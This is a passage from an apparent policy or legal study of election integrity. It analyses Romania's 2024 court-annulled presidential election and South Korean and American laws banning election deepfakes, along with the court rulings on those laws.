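As the reply says, precaution can't settle whether to act, but it can help lawmakers choose between measures. Early measures should do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and they should help researchers find out how large it is. Parliaments could require public archives of AI advertisements, and let independent researchers ask each chatbot the same political questions every week and publish how the answers change. They could also make companies keep records of the instructions they give their chatbots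 during a campaign, which a court could inspect in a dispute. None of these measures stops anyone from speaking. Stricter rules, such as a ban on impersonating candidates, could expire after one or two elections unless parliament renews them in light of the new evidence.

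## Romania: the annulled presidential election of 2024

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election between its two rounds. The judges relied mainly on intelligence papers made public two days earlier, and cited the opaque use of AI as one reason for their decision. No court in Europe had annulled a national election over a candidate's online campaign before, and nobody could tell the judges how many votes the campaign had changed.

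### From the first round to the rerun

Romanians elect their president in two rounds unless someone wins an absolute majority in the first. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first with 22.94 percent, more than two million votes, although polls had put him in single figures. Elena Lasconi, the leader of a centre-right opposition party, came second, fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Neither of the two governing parties therefore had a candidate in the run-off scheduled for 8 December.

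Two rivals asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round, alleging breaches of campaign finance rules and deception of voters. On 28 November the judges ordered a recount. The same day the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, convened the Supreme Council of National Defence, which said that the video platform TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure and preferential treatment. The judges confirmed the result on 2 December. Iohannis declassified the council's intelligence papers on 4 December, and two days later the judges unanimously annulled the entire election, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). Romanians abroad had already started voting in the run-off.

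The judges ordered the whole election rerun, including candidate registration, and extended Iohannis's term until a successor took office. The extension looked bad because he had released the papers that led to the ruling. He resigned in February 2025, before parliament could vote on suspending him.

Georgescu tried to stand again, but on 9 March 2025 the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy, reasoning that he could not meet the conditions for the rerun because his breaches of the rules had led to the annulment. The Constitutional Court upheld the decision two days later. The bureau also drew on an October 2024 ruling in which the court had barred another far-right politician, Diana Șoșoacă, on the ground that her statements against the constitution's commitment to the EU and NATO showed she would not respect the constitution. No statute spelled out that ground for exclusion. Israel's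 judges had filled a similar gap in the law in *Yeredor* in 1965.

The rerun took place on 4 and 18 May. George Simion, who leads the nationalist Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), won the first round with about 41 percent but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 percent to 53.6. Eunews reported that Simion announced a request to annul this election as well, alleging foreign interference without presenting evidence. The judges rejected the request.

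The ruling immediately drew accusations that the governing parties were entrenching themselves. PISM (2024), a Polish research institute, reported that Ciolacu supported the ruling, while Georgescu and AUR called it a judicial coup. The ruling gave the governing parties a second chance at an election they had lost, but their joint candidate came third in May 2025. Lasconi, who might have won the presidency two days after the ruling, had warned that an annulment would cause "unbearable social tension", according to G4Media.

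### The court's reasoning

The Constitutional Court opened the case on its own initiative (*ex officio*). It relied on an article of the constitution that makes it responsible for ensuring that presidential elections follow the proper procedure and for confirming their results. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the Court's findings, which concern voters, equality between candidates, money and technology.

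The judges held that voters have a right to form their own opinion, which includes a right to accurate information about the candidates, online as well as offline, and a right to protection from unlawful and disproportionate influence on their vote. They found that both rights had been impaired. They also found the contest unequal, because social media algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate and his material lacked the markings that Romanian law requires on election advertising. He had declared campaign spending of zero lei, which the judges considered impossible for a campaign of that size. They found that his non-transparent and manipulative use of digital technologies and AI had given him a clear advantage, but they did not object to campaigns using AI openly.

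The right to accurate information is the most ambitious of these ideas. It makes an accurately informed electorate a legal requirement, which judges can enforce by cancelling a vote. Constitutional election law had mostly protected voters from pressure by the state, but this right also requires the state to protect them from other people's campaigns. A court that applied the right literally could annul almost any election.

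The finding about money is much narrower and easier to defend. Romania's campaign finance law predated the election and applied to every candidate, and a declaration of zero spending is public, so anyone can compare it with the campaign. If the judges had based their ruling on this breach, they would not have needed a theory of how well informed voters must be, but they would still have had to show that the undeclared spending was Georgescu's or that he had accepted it as support.

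### What was alleged, and what investigators found

The declassified papers came from the interior ministry, the domestic and foreign intelligence services and the agency that runs the state's secure communications. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, influencers paid to promote Georgescu, and tens of thousands of cyberattacks on election computers. They compared these methods with Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove that Russia had directed this one.

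Anyone could verify that Georgescu had declared no spending and that many videos promoting him carried no election markings, but the other claims depended on the intelligence services' word. According to Rachieru (2026), *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*, the president's office has since acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete because there was too little time to check it, though it insists that later checks confirmed it.

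Investigators have traced some of the money. The businessman Bogdan Peșchir paid $381,000 through TikTok to people who promoted Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November, according to the papers as reported in The Brussels Times' *ECHR rejects appeal against Romanian presidential election annulment*. Prosecutors had him arrested in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the funding of another influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, one of the two governing parties. Influencers had described the qualities of a good president without naming anybody, and comments under their videos then recommended Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to help him. If Snoop's account is right, a rival party had paid for part of the exposure that the judges held against Georgescu.

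The clearest evidence of a foreign operation came nine months after the annulment. The Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* describes a September 2025 report by the prosecutor general's office on a coordinated network linked to Russia. Advertising companies had created fake social media pages, including more than 2,000 on Facebook, and copies of trusted news sites. They first used these to find receptive audiences and spread distrust of the government, then to support Georgescu as polling day approached.

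Prosecutors also accuse Georgescu of complicity in an attempted coup by the mercenary Horațiu Potra and 21 others, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). Police stopped Potra on his way to Bucharest after the annulment, so even a conviction could not justify the ruling in hindsight.

AI played only a small part in the case. The judges identified no deepfake or other AI-generated item that had misled voters. TikTok's recommendation system, a form of AI, decided which videos people saw, but it did so for every candidate. The prosecutors listed AI-generated content as one tool alongside fake pages, cloned websites and paid advertisements. When the president's office restated the grounds for the annulment in November 2026, it mentioned algorithms, unlabelled advertising and undeclared money, but not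 AI. Most of the campaign would have worked without generative AI, and a law covering only AI would have missed most of it. Rules on who pays for online promotion would have been more useful.

It is much less clear how many votes the operation moved. The president's office argues that the effect was evident, because a candidate who stood at 3 percent two weeks before the vote won 23 percent. But the rise could have other explanations. Georgescu may have persuaded undecided voters, and the polls may have missed some of his supporters. The runner-up, Lasconi, had also campaigned against the political establishment, which suggests that many voters wanted an outsider.

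Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third, so covert promotion would have had to supply about one in six of his votes to account for his place in the run-off. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. In November 2024 Georgescu and Simion won about 37 percent between them, and in the May 2025 rerun Simion won 41 percent without Georgescu on the ballot. This suggests that covert promotion did not create most of Georgescu's support, since otherwise some of it should have disappeared by then, although anger about the annulment may have replaced any votes that were lost.

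### The ruling against the Venice Commission's standards

The president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. The Commission published its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* on 27 January 2025 but declined to examine the Romanian ruling. *Venice Commission*, an analysis by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, examined the ruling and found several violations.

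The ruling fails most clearly on its legal basis. The Commission pointed out that courts normally react to cases that others bring, and that a power to annul elections on their own initiative would be enormous. If a court has this power at all, the law should regulate it clearly and confine it to exceptional circumstances. The Romanian judges had only a general clause about supervising elections. Romania's presidential election law contains detailed rules on annulment, but these require an application from a competitor, and the judges did not mention them. APADOR-CH adds that the judges acted after the deadlines for complaints had passed, and that they justified opening the case by citing their own earlier rulings.

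The procedure was no better. The Commission requires some form of hearing or consultation, even when a court acts on its own initiative, so that the people affected can submit arguments and evidence. Neither Georgescu nor Lasconi had that opportunity. Pușcaș (2026), in *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024* ("The Presidential Administration responds to AUR's report on the annulment of the 2024 elections"), reports that the president's office blames gaps in the law on the right to a defence. This excuse is weak because the judges could have asked both finalists for written comments within a day.

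The Commission would prefer the highest electoral body to take such decisions and the highest court to review them. In Romania the constitutional court made the decision itself, and nobody could appeal. APADOR-CH counts this as a violation, but the Commission's report accepts that a constitutional court may be both the first and the final instance. The more practical objection is that no other body had tested the intelligence papers before the judges relied on them.

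An annulment also requires irregularities that may have affected the outcome. The Commission required "genuine and objective doubts" about the result and thought that demanding proof would go too far. The Green European Journal describes a stricter requirement, a duty to show a direct effect. The Commission noted that Romania is among the countries whose law also appears to be stricter than its own standard, requiring that an effect be more likely than not. A court that opens a case on its own initiative must also explain why it believes the result may have been different.

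The Romanian judges did not try to meet the Commission's test, although they had a good argument. Lasconi had beaten Ciolacu to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so a covert campaign that drew even slightly more voters from one of them than from the other could have changed who reached the run-off. This argument would have met the test better than any claim about how Georgescu came first.

The ruling partly satisfies the ban on relying solely on classified material. The judges used declassified papers, but these were summaries of evidence that remained secret. The Commission's reason for the ban was that the public must be able to verify such decisions, and Romanians could verify only the zero declaration and the missing markings.

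The remaining standard is that annulment should be a last resort. The Commission said that campaign problems should be resolved as they occur. The electoral bureau had decided before the vote that Georgescu's material needed proper labels, but TikTok did not fully comply. Romania's authorities thus failed to enforce a mild rule while it could still have helped, then overreacted with the most drastic measure available.

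Stefan Hofmann, who heads a German political foundation's office in Romania, told the Green European Journal that the authorities could have considered disqualifying Georgescu and letting the run-off go ahead. That would have respected the votes for the other candidates, but left open who should face Lasconi. The judges could also have ordered a repeat of the first round with the same candidates. Instead they annulled the whole process, which reopened registration. This allowed the electoral bureau to exclude Georgescu and Dan, who had not stood in 2024, to run and win.

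Austria's annulment of its presidential run-off in 2016 came much closer to meeting the standards. The losing party brought the case, and the judges heard witnesses in public. They found that officials had mishandled postal ballots and released results too early. The irregular handling affected about 78,000 votes, more than twice the winner's margin of about 31,000, so the judges could show that the result might have been different. The same two candidates then ran again. The votes changed by online influence can rarely be counted this way, which is a reason to demand more care from judges who annul an election because of it.

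However, the Romanian judges avoided the circularity problem by acting before the suspected manipulation had put anyone in office. Earlier parliaments and presidents had appointed all of them, so their mandate did not depend on the disputed vote. If Georgescu had become president, he would have chaired the Supreme Council of National Defence and could have kept its papers secret. This is a strong argument for acting quickly, but it does not explain why the judges gave so few reasons.

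### Georgescu's case in Strasbourg

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024 and asked it to suspend the annulment. The Court rejected this request on 21 January 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, *Request for interim measures refused concerning Romania*, 2025). A committee of three judges then unanimously declared his whole application inadmissible, in a decision published on 6 March.

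Georgescu's main complaint concerned the right to free elections. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees this right for "the choice of the legislature", and the judges found that Romania's president is not part of the legislature. The president can send a law back to parliament once but cannot propose or pass laws. The right to a fair trial did not apply either, because the dispute concerned a political right, not a civil right or a criminal charge. Georgescu also complained about freedom of expression and association but gave no arguments.

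The European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025) explains that the Court "neither agreed nor disagreed" with the Romanian ruling, so supporters of the annulment can't count its decision as an endorsement. The decision also reveals a gap in protection, because a German party can challenge its ban in Strasbourg, but a presidential candidate who loses an election because of a court ruling usually cannot, even in countries where the president is powerful.

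The court has gone further in a case about parliamentary elections. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), three former members of parliament complained that Britain had failed to investigate Russian interference properly. *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control* (Grabenwarter, 2026), by an Austrian constitutional judge who helped to draft the Venice Commission's report, discusses the judgment. The court accepted that disinformation can seriously threaten democracy and that states have a duty to protect elections against it. But it left governments wide discretion over how to do this, partly because the effect of disinformation on voters is uncertain, and it found that Britain had done enough through inquiries, new laws and specialised units.

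*Bradshaw* gives some support to both sides of the Romanian dispute. It confirms that a state may not ignore online manipulation, and the Romanian judges based the right to accurate information on the same idea. But the British measures that satisfied the court were general and did not overturn any election result.

### The dispute two years later

On 23 November 2026 AUR presented a 436-page report titled "How the vote of 9.4 million citizens was annulled". Laura Gherasim, an AUR deputy who chairs a parliamentary committee on abuses and corruption, oversaw it. Rachieru (2026), in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* ("What AUR's report on the annulment of the 2024 presidential election contains"), says the report covers the ruling, the intelligence services, the TikTok campaign and the European Commission's role. According to Cristescu (2026), in *Raportul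 AUR despre anularea alegerilor* ("AUR's report on the annulment of the elections"), the party argues that neither finalist represented the government and that the accusation of Russian interference served several interests at once, as a "common language" between them.

The president's office replied the next day that the report contained no new legal arguments and that the ruling did not rest on foreign interference. Dan repeated on 27 November that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, "Nicușor Dan on the annulment of the presidential election"). This is consistent with his earlier statement that Georgescu had "without a doubt" benefited from Russian infrastructure, because Georgescu could have benefited without that being the basis of the ruling. It also fits the Venice Commission's observation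 that the ruling does not explicitly mention external influence.

But many well-informed people had understood the ruling differently. *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025*, published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes the ruling as based on evidence of foreign interference, and Marcia attributes it to massive Russian attacks. If experts disagree about why judges annulled an election, the judges did not explain their reasons clearly enough for the voters whose ballots they cancelled. Dan had promised a detailed report on the annulment, at first for January 2026, but had still not published it when AUR presented its own.

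Simina Tănăsescu, the president of the Constitutional Court, defended the ruling in April 2026. Romania Insider reports that she named three grounds for it: the rights of voters, the rights of candidates and campaign finance. She said that the judges could not have established the violations earlier, and that she had never felt direct political pressure. She overstated the Venice Commission's support when she said that it had backed these reasons, since the Commission expressly declined to assess the ruling. In November she said that the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI, according to Ilie (2026), in *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* ("The president of the Constitutional Court speaks about the annulment of the 2024 elections"). The ruling did draw attention to those risks, but AI was the least documented part of the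 case.

In an interview on the second anniversary, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the same court, called the annulment a "black stain" on its history (Novacovici and Hera 2026, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*). His criticism is harder to dismiss than AUR's, because he once led the court himself and did not lose an election through the ruling.

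The annulment has not won the court public support. The Green European Journal cites a poll taken shortly afterwards in which 62 percent of respondents considered it a bad decision. In January 2026 Georgescu was the most trusted politician in another poll, with 36 percent, and AUR led a third with about 38 percent. OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), an analysis by a Polish research centre, had predicted within days that the annulment would strengthen the radical right. Austerity and the fall of a government also helped AUR, so the ruling is only one cause of its rise. But one of the judges' stated aims was to restore citizens' confidence, and that has clearly not happened.

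### Statutory thresholds or judicial improvisation

Marcia uses the Romanian ruling as her main example of digital militant democracy, in which states defend elections against digital manipulation. She accepts the judges' starting point. In her view, a vote is free only if voters can make an informed choice, so constitutional protection extends to the digital environment. But she objects to leaving judges to decide alone, after a vote, how much manipulation is too much.

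She concedes that improvisation lets judges react to techniques that no legislature foresaw. But it also leaves candidates unable to know in advance what will invalidate a victory. She proposes instead to add unlawful digital interference to the existing procedures for correcting false campaign claims and for challenging results. The law would define the interference and specify who may complain and which body decides. Courts, electoral authorities and cybersecurity agencies would cooperate, so that decisions rest on technical findings instead of a "general impression".

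Lawmakers can fix the procedure for annulling an election in detail and describe the forbidden interference in more general terms. A narrow definition of interference would become outdated as technology changes, and the Venice Commission warned that an exhaustive list of grounds for annulment may leave a state unable to react to new forms of intrusion. But most of what went wrong in Romania had little to do with technology. A statute could have required an application, a hearing, a minimum standard of proof and a reasoned finding about the result, even if its drafters had not foreseen TikTok.

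Marcia's example of a party that circulates a deepfake of itself shows why this matters. Suppose a party that is behind in the polls secretly pays someone to spread a forged recording of its own leader accepting a bribe. If the party wins, it says nothing. If it loses, it asks the court to annul the election and presents the recording as proof that voters were deceived. If the court considers only whether an irregularity may have affected the outcome, the party's case is stronger the more people heard the recording. Investigators might need months to find out who forged it, but the court has only days to rule.

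A quick correction procedure is the best defence against this trick. If an authority can declare the recording fake and have platforms label or remove it before the vote, the losing party has less damage to complain about. The party would also have to report the fake when it appeared, and a court could reject a complaint saved until after the count. This fits the Venice Commission's rule that candidates should challenge violations as soon as they occur. The procedure would not help if the recording appeared just before the vote, as one did in Slovakia.

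Numerical thresholds are less reliable here. If a law allowed annulment whenever a fake reached a million people, a party that wanted an annulment would know how much reach to buy. Large reach should be necessary for an annulment but never sufficient, and the court should also consider the margin of victory and who stood to gain. The court could also borrow the German rule on when a party is responsible for its supporters' acts.

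In January 2025, the Romanian government issued an emergency ordinance that requires labels on online campaign material and obliges platforms to remove unlawful material within five hours of an order from the electoral bureau. This gives the authorities a milder and faster remedy than they had in 2024, but it leaves the conditions for annulling an election as vague as before.

Parliament could settle those conditions, but its own mandate raises the circularity problem. Romanians elected it on 1 December 2024, a week after the annulled first round and amid the same online campaigns, and nobody annulled that result. AUR and two smaller far-right parties won about a third of the vote. The parties that supported the annulment still have a strong reason to limit the court's power soon. Parliament and the president choose the judges, a third of them every three years, and the next parliamentary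 election is due in 2028. If AUR wins it, the party will help choose judges who can annul an election on their own initiative, without a hearing, and with a precedent to cite.

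## South Korea and the United States: bans on election deepfakes

South Korea and several American states tried to avoid Romania's problem by legislating before the campaign. When South Korean lawmakers looked abroad for models in late 2023, one cited California, which banned deceptive deepfakes for 60 days before an election, and Texas, which banned them for 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. The lawmakers settled on 90 days and added prison sentences. South Korea has since enforced its ban in three nationwide elections, while federal judges have stopped American states from applying similar laws to the people who challenged them.

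### South Korea's 90-day rule

Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act took effect in late January 2024. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), it prohibits producing, editing, distributing, screening or posting deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. The ban covers AI-made sound, images and video that are used for campaigning and are hard to tell from reality. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $34,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

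During the rest of the year, campaigns may use deepfakes but must label them or pay a fine. The lawmaker who cited California explained that using false content would count as spreading false information even with a label, and that the penalty would be harsher without one.

Within the 90 days, officials only need to establish that a video was made with AI, looks real and was used to campaign. They don't have to decide whether it is true. The rule also applies equally to flattering and hostile fakes. In the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's team answered voters' questions through "AI Yoon", a digital double that it openly presented as such. The law now forbids this too, although AI Yoon deceived nobody. South Korea has limited its officials' discretion by banning some harmless material as well.

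The circularity problem hardly affected the ban. The National Assembly that passed it was elected in April 2020, before anyone could make convincing fakes cheaply. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly and President Yoon could veto laws, so neither side could easily have written the ban to favor itself.

### Thousands of deletions, few prosecutions

The National Election Commission, which runs South Korea's elections, looks for deepfakes online and asks websites to delete them. It made 388 such requests for the 2024 general election and 10,510 for the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Digital Today put the total for the 2026 local elections at 10,319 on 27 May, a week before the vote.

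These figures depend partly on how hard the authorities looked. Police set up special teams for election crime in February 2026, and Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government had developed a model to detect deepfakes in time for the June vote. The last two totals are also hard to compare because a presidential election has a few candidates and local elections have thousands.

Punishment is much rarer than deletion. The commission filed its first criminal complaint over deepfakes in May 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that the accused allegedly posted images of candidates in prison uniform 35 times and made videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. During that campaign, police had not yet charged anyone under the new provision, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast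 shadow over South Korea's presidential election*. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reports that two people in a small city were fined 5 million won each that December.

The pattern continued in 2026. *Deepfakes, real votes* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that by about 20 May the commission had sent 8,832 deletion requests but had made only two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings. That is about one further step for every 250 deletion requests. This restraint is sensible, because most people who post a crude joke about a candidate don't deserve prison. But a professional operator can work out that the likely penalty for a fake is losing the post. The Jerusalem Post found the same weakness in Israel's system.

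Deletion doesn't always work either. Jeong Heeyong, an opposition member of the Assembly, complained that many illegal election posts stayed online after the authorities had detected them. His figures, in Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*, cover four elections between 2022 and 2025. They include 10,898 deepfake violations and 176,226 violations of the rules on publishing opinion polls, so deepfakes were a small part of the commission's work. The deepfake figure equals the sum of the commission's requests for 2024 and 2025.

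The totals do not separate dangerous forgeries from trivial ones. In a more serious case, a candidate's campaign in the 2026 race for governor of South Gyeongsang province allegedly made and spread deepfakes to defame an opponent. OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that police suspected public officials of taking part. Police counted 4,191 election offenders of all kinds after the June vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* (2026). The time limit for bringing cases expired on 3 December, six months after polling day.

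### Who enforces the ban

South Korea's election commission is a guarantor institution established by the constitution. The president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of its nine members, so no single branch controls it. But when President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, he sent soldiers to the commission's offices, and he later justified this by claiming that its computer systems were vulnerable to election fraud. Parliament lifted martial law within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

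The commission has also damaged its own reputation. In the local elections of June 2026, dozens of polling stations ran short of ballot papers. Protesters demanded a nationwide revote, and police opened a criminal investigation (Jung, 2026, *Election commission faces probe, major overhaul*). In October, a special counsel found that staff at 30 local election commissions had falsified voter turnout entries (Yoon, 2026, *Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions*). Neither scandal involved deepfakes, but voters who know that officials falsified turnout records have less reason to believe them when they call a video false, and the commission's opponents can use the falsified records to dismiss a correct ruling.

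The government has taken a larger role in enforcement. In April 2026 Prime Minister Kim Min-seok, appearing with the justice and interior ministers, promised to punish fake news during the election as severely as the law allowed, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). The interior ministry also coordinates the agencies involved and publishes the deletion figures. These ministers serve in a government whose party was contesting the election. Nobody has shown that they directed enforcement against opponents, but leaving detection and publicity to the commission would give people less reason to suspect it.

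A contributor to Verfassungsblog calls the South Korean law a blanket criminal ban and places it in a regional trend with laws against false information in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Singapore lets a minister decide what is false, while South Korea's Article 82-8 does not depend on falsehood. The criticism that the ban is too broad is stronger. South Korea's Constitutional Court has rejected broad campaign restrictions before. In 2011 it held that a general ban on campaign material before elections could not extend to the internet, and in 2021 it struck down a requirement to verify the identity of people who commented on news sites during campaigns. Article 82-8 covers labelled and consensual deepfakes, so it could face similar objections.

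### California's two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on his platform X without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Harris, responded that such manipulation of a voice "should be illegal" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

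Newsom signed two bills on 17 September, and Kohls's lawyers sued minutes later, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The institute, which represents Kohls, says that legislators worked with the governor's office to replace an exemption for satire with a labelling duty. One of the bills dated from February, so Kohls's video did not inspire it. But Newsom had one particular critic of his party's candidate in mind when he signed the bills, which shows that a general rule written in advance can still be aimed at a particular person.

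The first law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove some deceptive election content, label the rest, and give Californians a way to report it. Platforms that did not comply could be sued. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws.

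Judge John Mendez therefore blocked AB 2655 in August 2025 for the two platforms that sued, X and the video site Rumble. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230 alone and leaves the free-speech claims undecided. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an online service, according to Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group that represents Rumble. Because the law regulates only platforms, this agreement means it is not enforced against anyone. The state has nevertheless appealed. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), Rumble's lawyers argue that the threat of lawsuits would push platforms to delete lawful criticism of politicians.

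The second law, AB 2839, applied to people who spread the material. It covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages.

### Why the judge rejected AB 2839

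The First Amendment to the US constitution protects freedom of speech, and it protects political speech most strongly. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech because of its content. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so. European courts ask similar questions when they assess proportionality, but American judges defer much less to legislators.

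In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Mendez agrees that political deepfakes endanger elections and that the state has a compelling interest in acting. He mentions the robocalls of January 2024, in which a voice resembling President Biden's urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But he rules against California because of how it wrote the law.

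His best argument is that AB 2839 was biased between viewpoints. The law punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one, so a supporter could invent a heroic rescue for a candidate, while an opponent could not invent a bribe. It also punished fakes that undermined confidence in an election but not fakes that inflated it. Officeholders attract more attacks than challengers do, and they want the public to trust the elections they have won, so both distinctions favour the people who wrote the law. South Korea's ban is cruder but does not have this bias.

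Mendez also found that AB 2839 went far beyond older exceptions to free speech. Defamation requires that the person suing was harmed, and fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it let almost anybody sue, including people who simply disliked the speaker's politics.

The law exempted satire if it carried a disclaimer, but the required lettering was so large that the disclaimer would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that this would "kill the joke". The wording was also too vague, because the same fake may harm a candidate with some voters and help them with others. Mendez gave the example of a video of a candidate calling for open borders. The state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal.

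Finally, California had not shown that milder measures would fail. Mendez suggested limiting the law to lies about when, where and how to vote, or allowing only candidates who had suffered harm to sue. He also pointed to fact-checking and to counter-speech, which means answering bad speech with more speech. The plaintiffs' expert had named X's chatbot Grok and its Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, as solutions that already worked on a large scale.

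This is the weakest part of the ruling. X had joined the litigation against California, and its owner had removed the context from the parody. The Brennan Center's tests also showed that chatbots are unreliable at identifying fakes. Mendez placed the burden of proof on the state, but California could hardly prove that fact-checking would fail, because researchers can't measure how many votes a deepfake moves. Counter-speech also needs time, which Slovakia's voters did not have in 2023.

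### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's law is older and harsher than California's. Since 2023, it has been a crime there to spread a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person shown, shortly before an election and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment makes state and local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office. Although the rule is set in advance, this penalty can undo the voters' choice after an election, and elected prosecutors decide whether to bring a case.

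Kohls sued there too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's version of the parody. They lost on procedural grounds, and the judges did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Colloton (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Kohls v. Ellison* that Kohls could not sue because his videos carried a parody label and therefore were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson could sue, but she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an urgent order and had voted for the law herself.

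A judge found in December 2025 that X, too, had not shown that Minnesota's deepfake law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X amended its case, and the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the new version as well, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

In Hawaii, a judge struck down a ban on recklessly distributing deceptive advertisements that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". That wording, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), is broad, since every campaign advertisement aims to change how people vote. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) regards the decision as an important victory for satire over an excessive law.

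Montana required disclaimers on negative AI advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that a judge stopped the state in September 2026 from enforcing the law against a political committee and the former Republican legislator who coordinated its advertising, so they could use AI in that autumn's races.

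| Law | What it bans or requires | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 82-8 | Bans realistic AI campaign material for 90 days | In force |
| California, AB 2655 | Requires large platforms to remove or label fakes | Blocked in August 2025; the state appealed |
| California, AB 2839 | Bans deceptive fakes likely to harm a candidate or trust in an election | Blocked for the plaintiffs in August 2025 |
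| Minnesota | Bans deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence a result | In force; challenges stuck on procedure |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Bans deceptive advertisements that risk harming a candidate or changing votes | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Montana | Requires disclaimers on negative AI advertisements | Blocked for one committee and its organiser in September 2026 |

The orders in California and Montana protect only the people who sued. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not extend such orders to anyone else. In August 2026 a federal appeals court likewise exempted a single conservative group from Minnesota's separate ban on election misinformation, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). After such an order, an advance rule still applies to everyone who did not sue, including those who could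 not afford to, so one committee in a Montana race may run AI advertisements without a disclaimer while its opponents still need one.

### Why American courts won't judge campaign truth

American judges have a historical reason to distrust laws against political lies. In 1798 a Federalist-controlled Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president. The act did not protect the vice-president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition. It expired on 3 March 1801, the last full day of President John Adams's term, so Jefferson's supporters could not use it against the Federalists. Prosecutors brought cases against opposition editors and a congressman, Matthew Lyon, whom Vermont's voters re-elected while he was in jail.

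A more recent Ohio law banned false statements about candidates. In 2010 Representative Steve Driehaus complained to the state's election commission about an anti-abortion group that planned to put up billboards saying he had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion. The claim was a matter of interpretation, based on his support for President Obama's health reform. After Driehaus's lawyers threatened legal action, the owner of the billboards refused to display the message, although no court had found that the group had lied. Driehaus lost his seat anyway, and federal courts later struck down the law.

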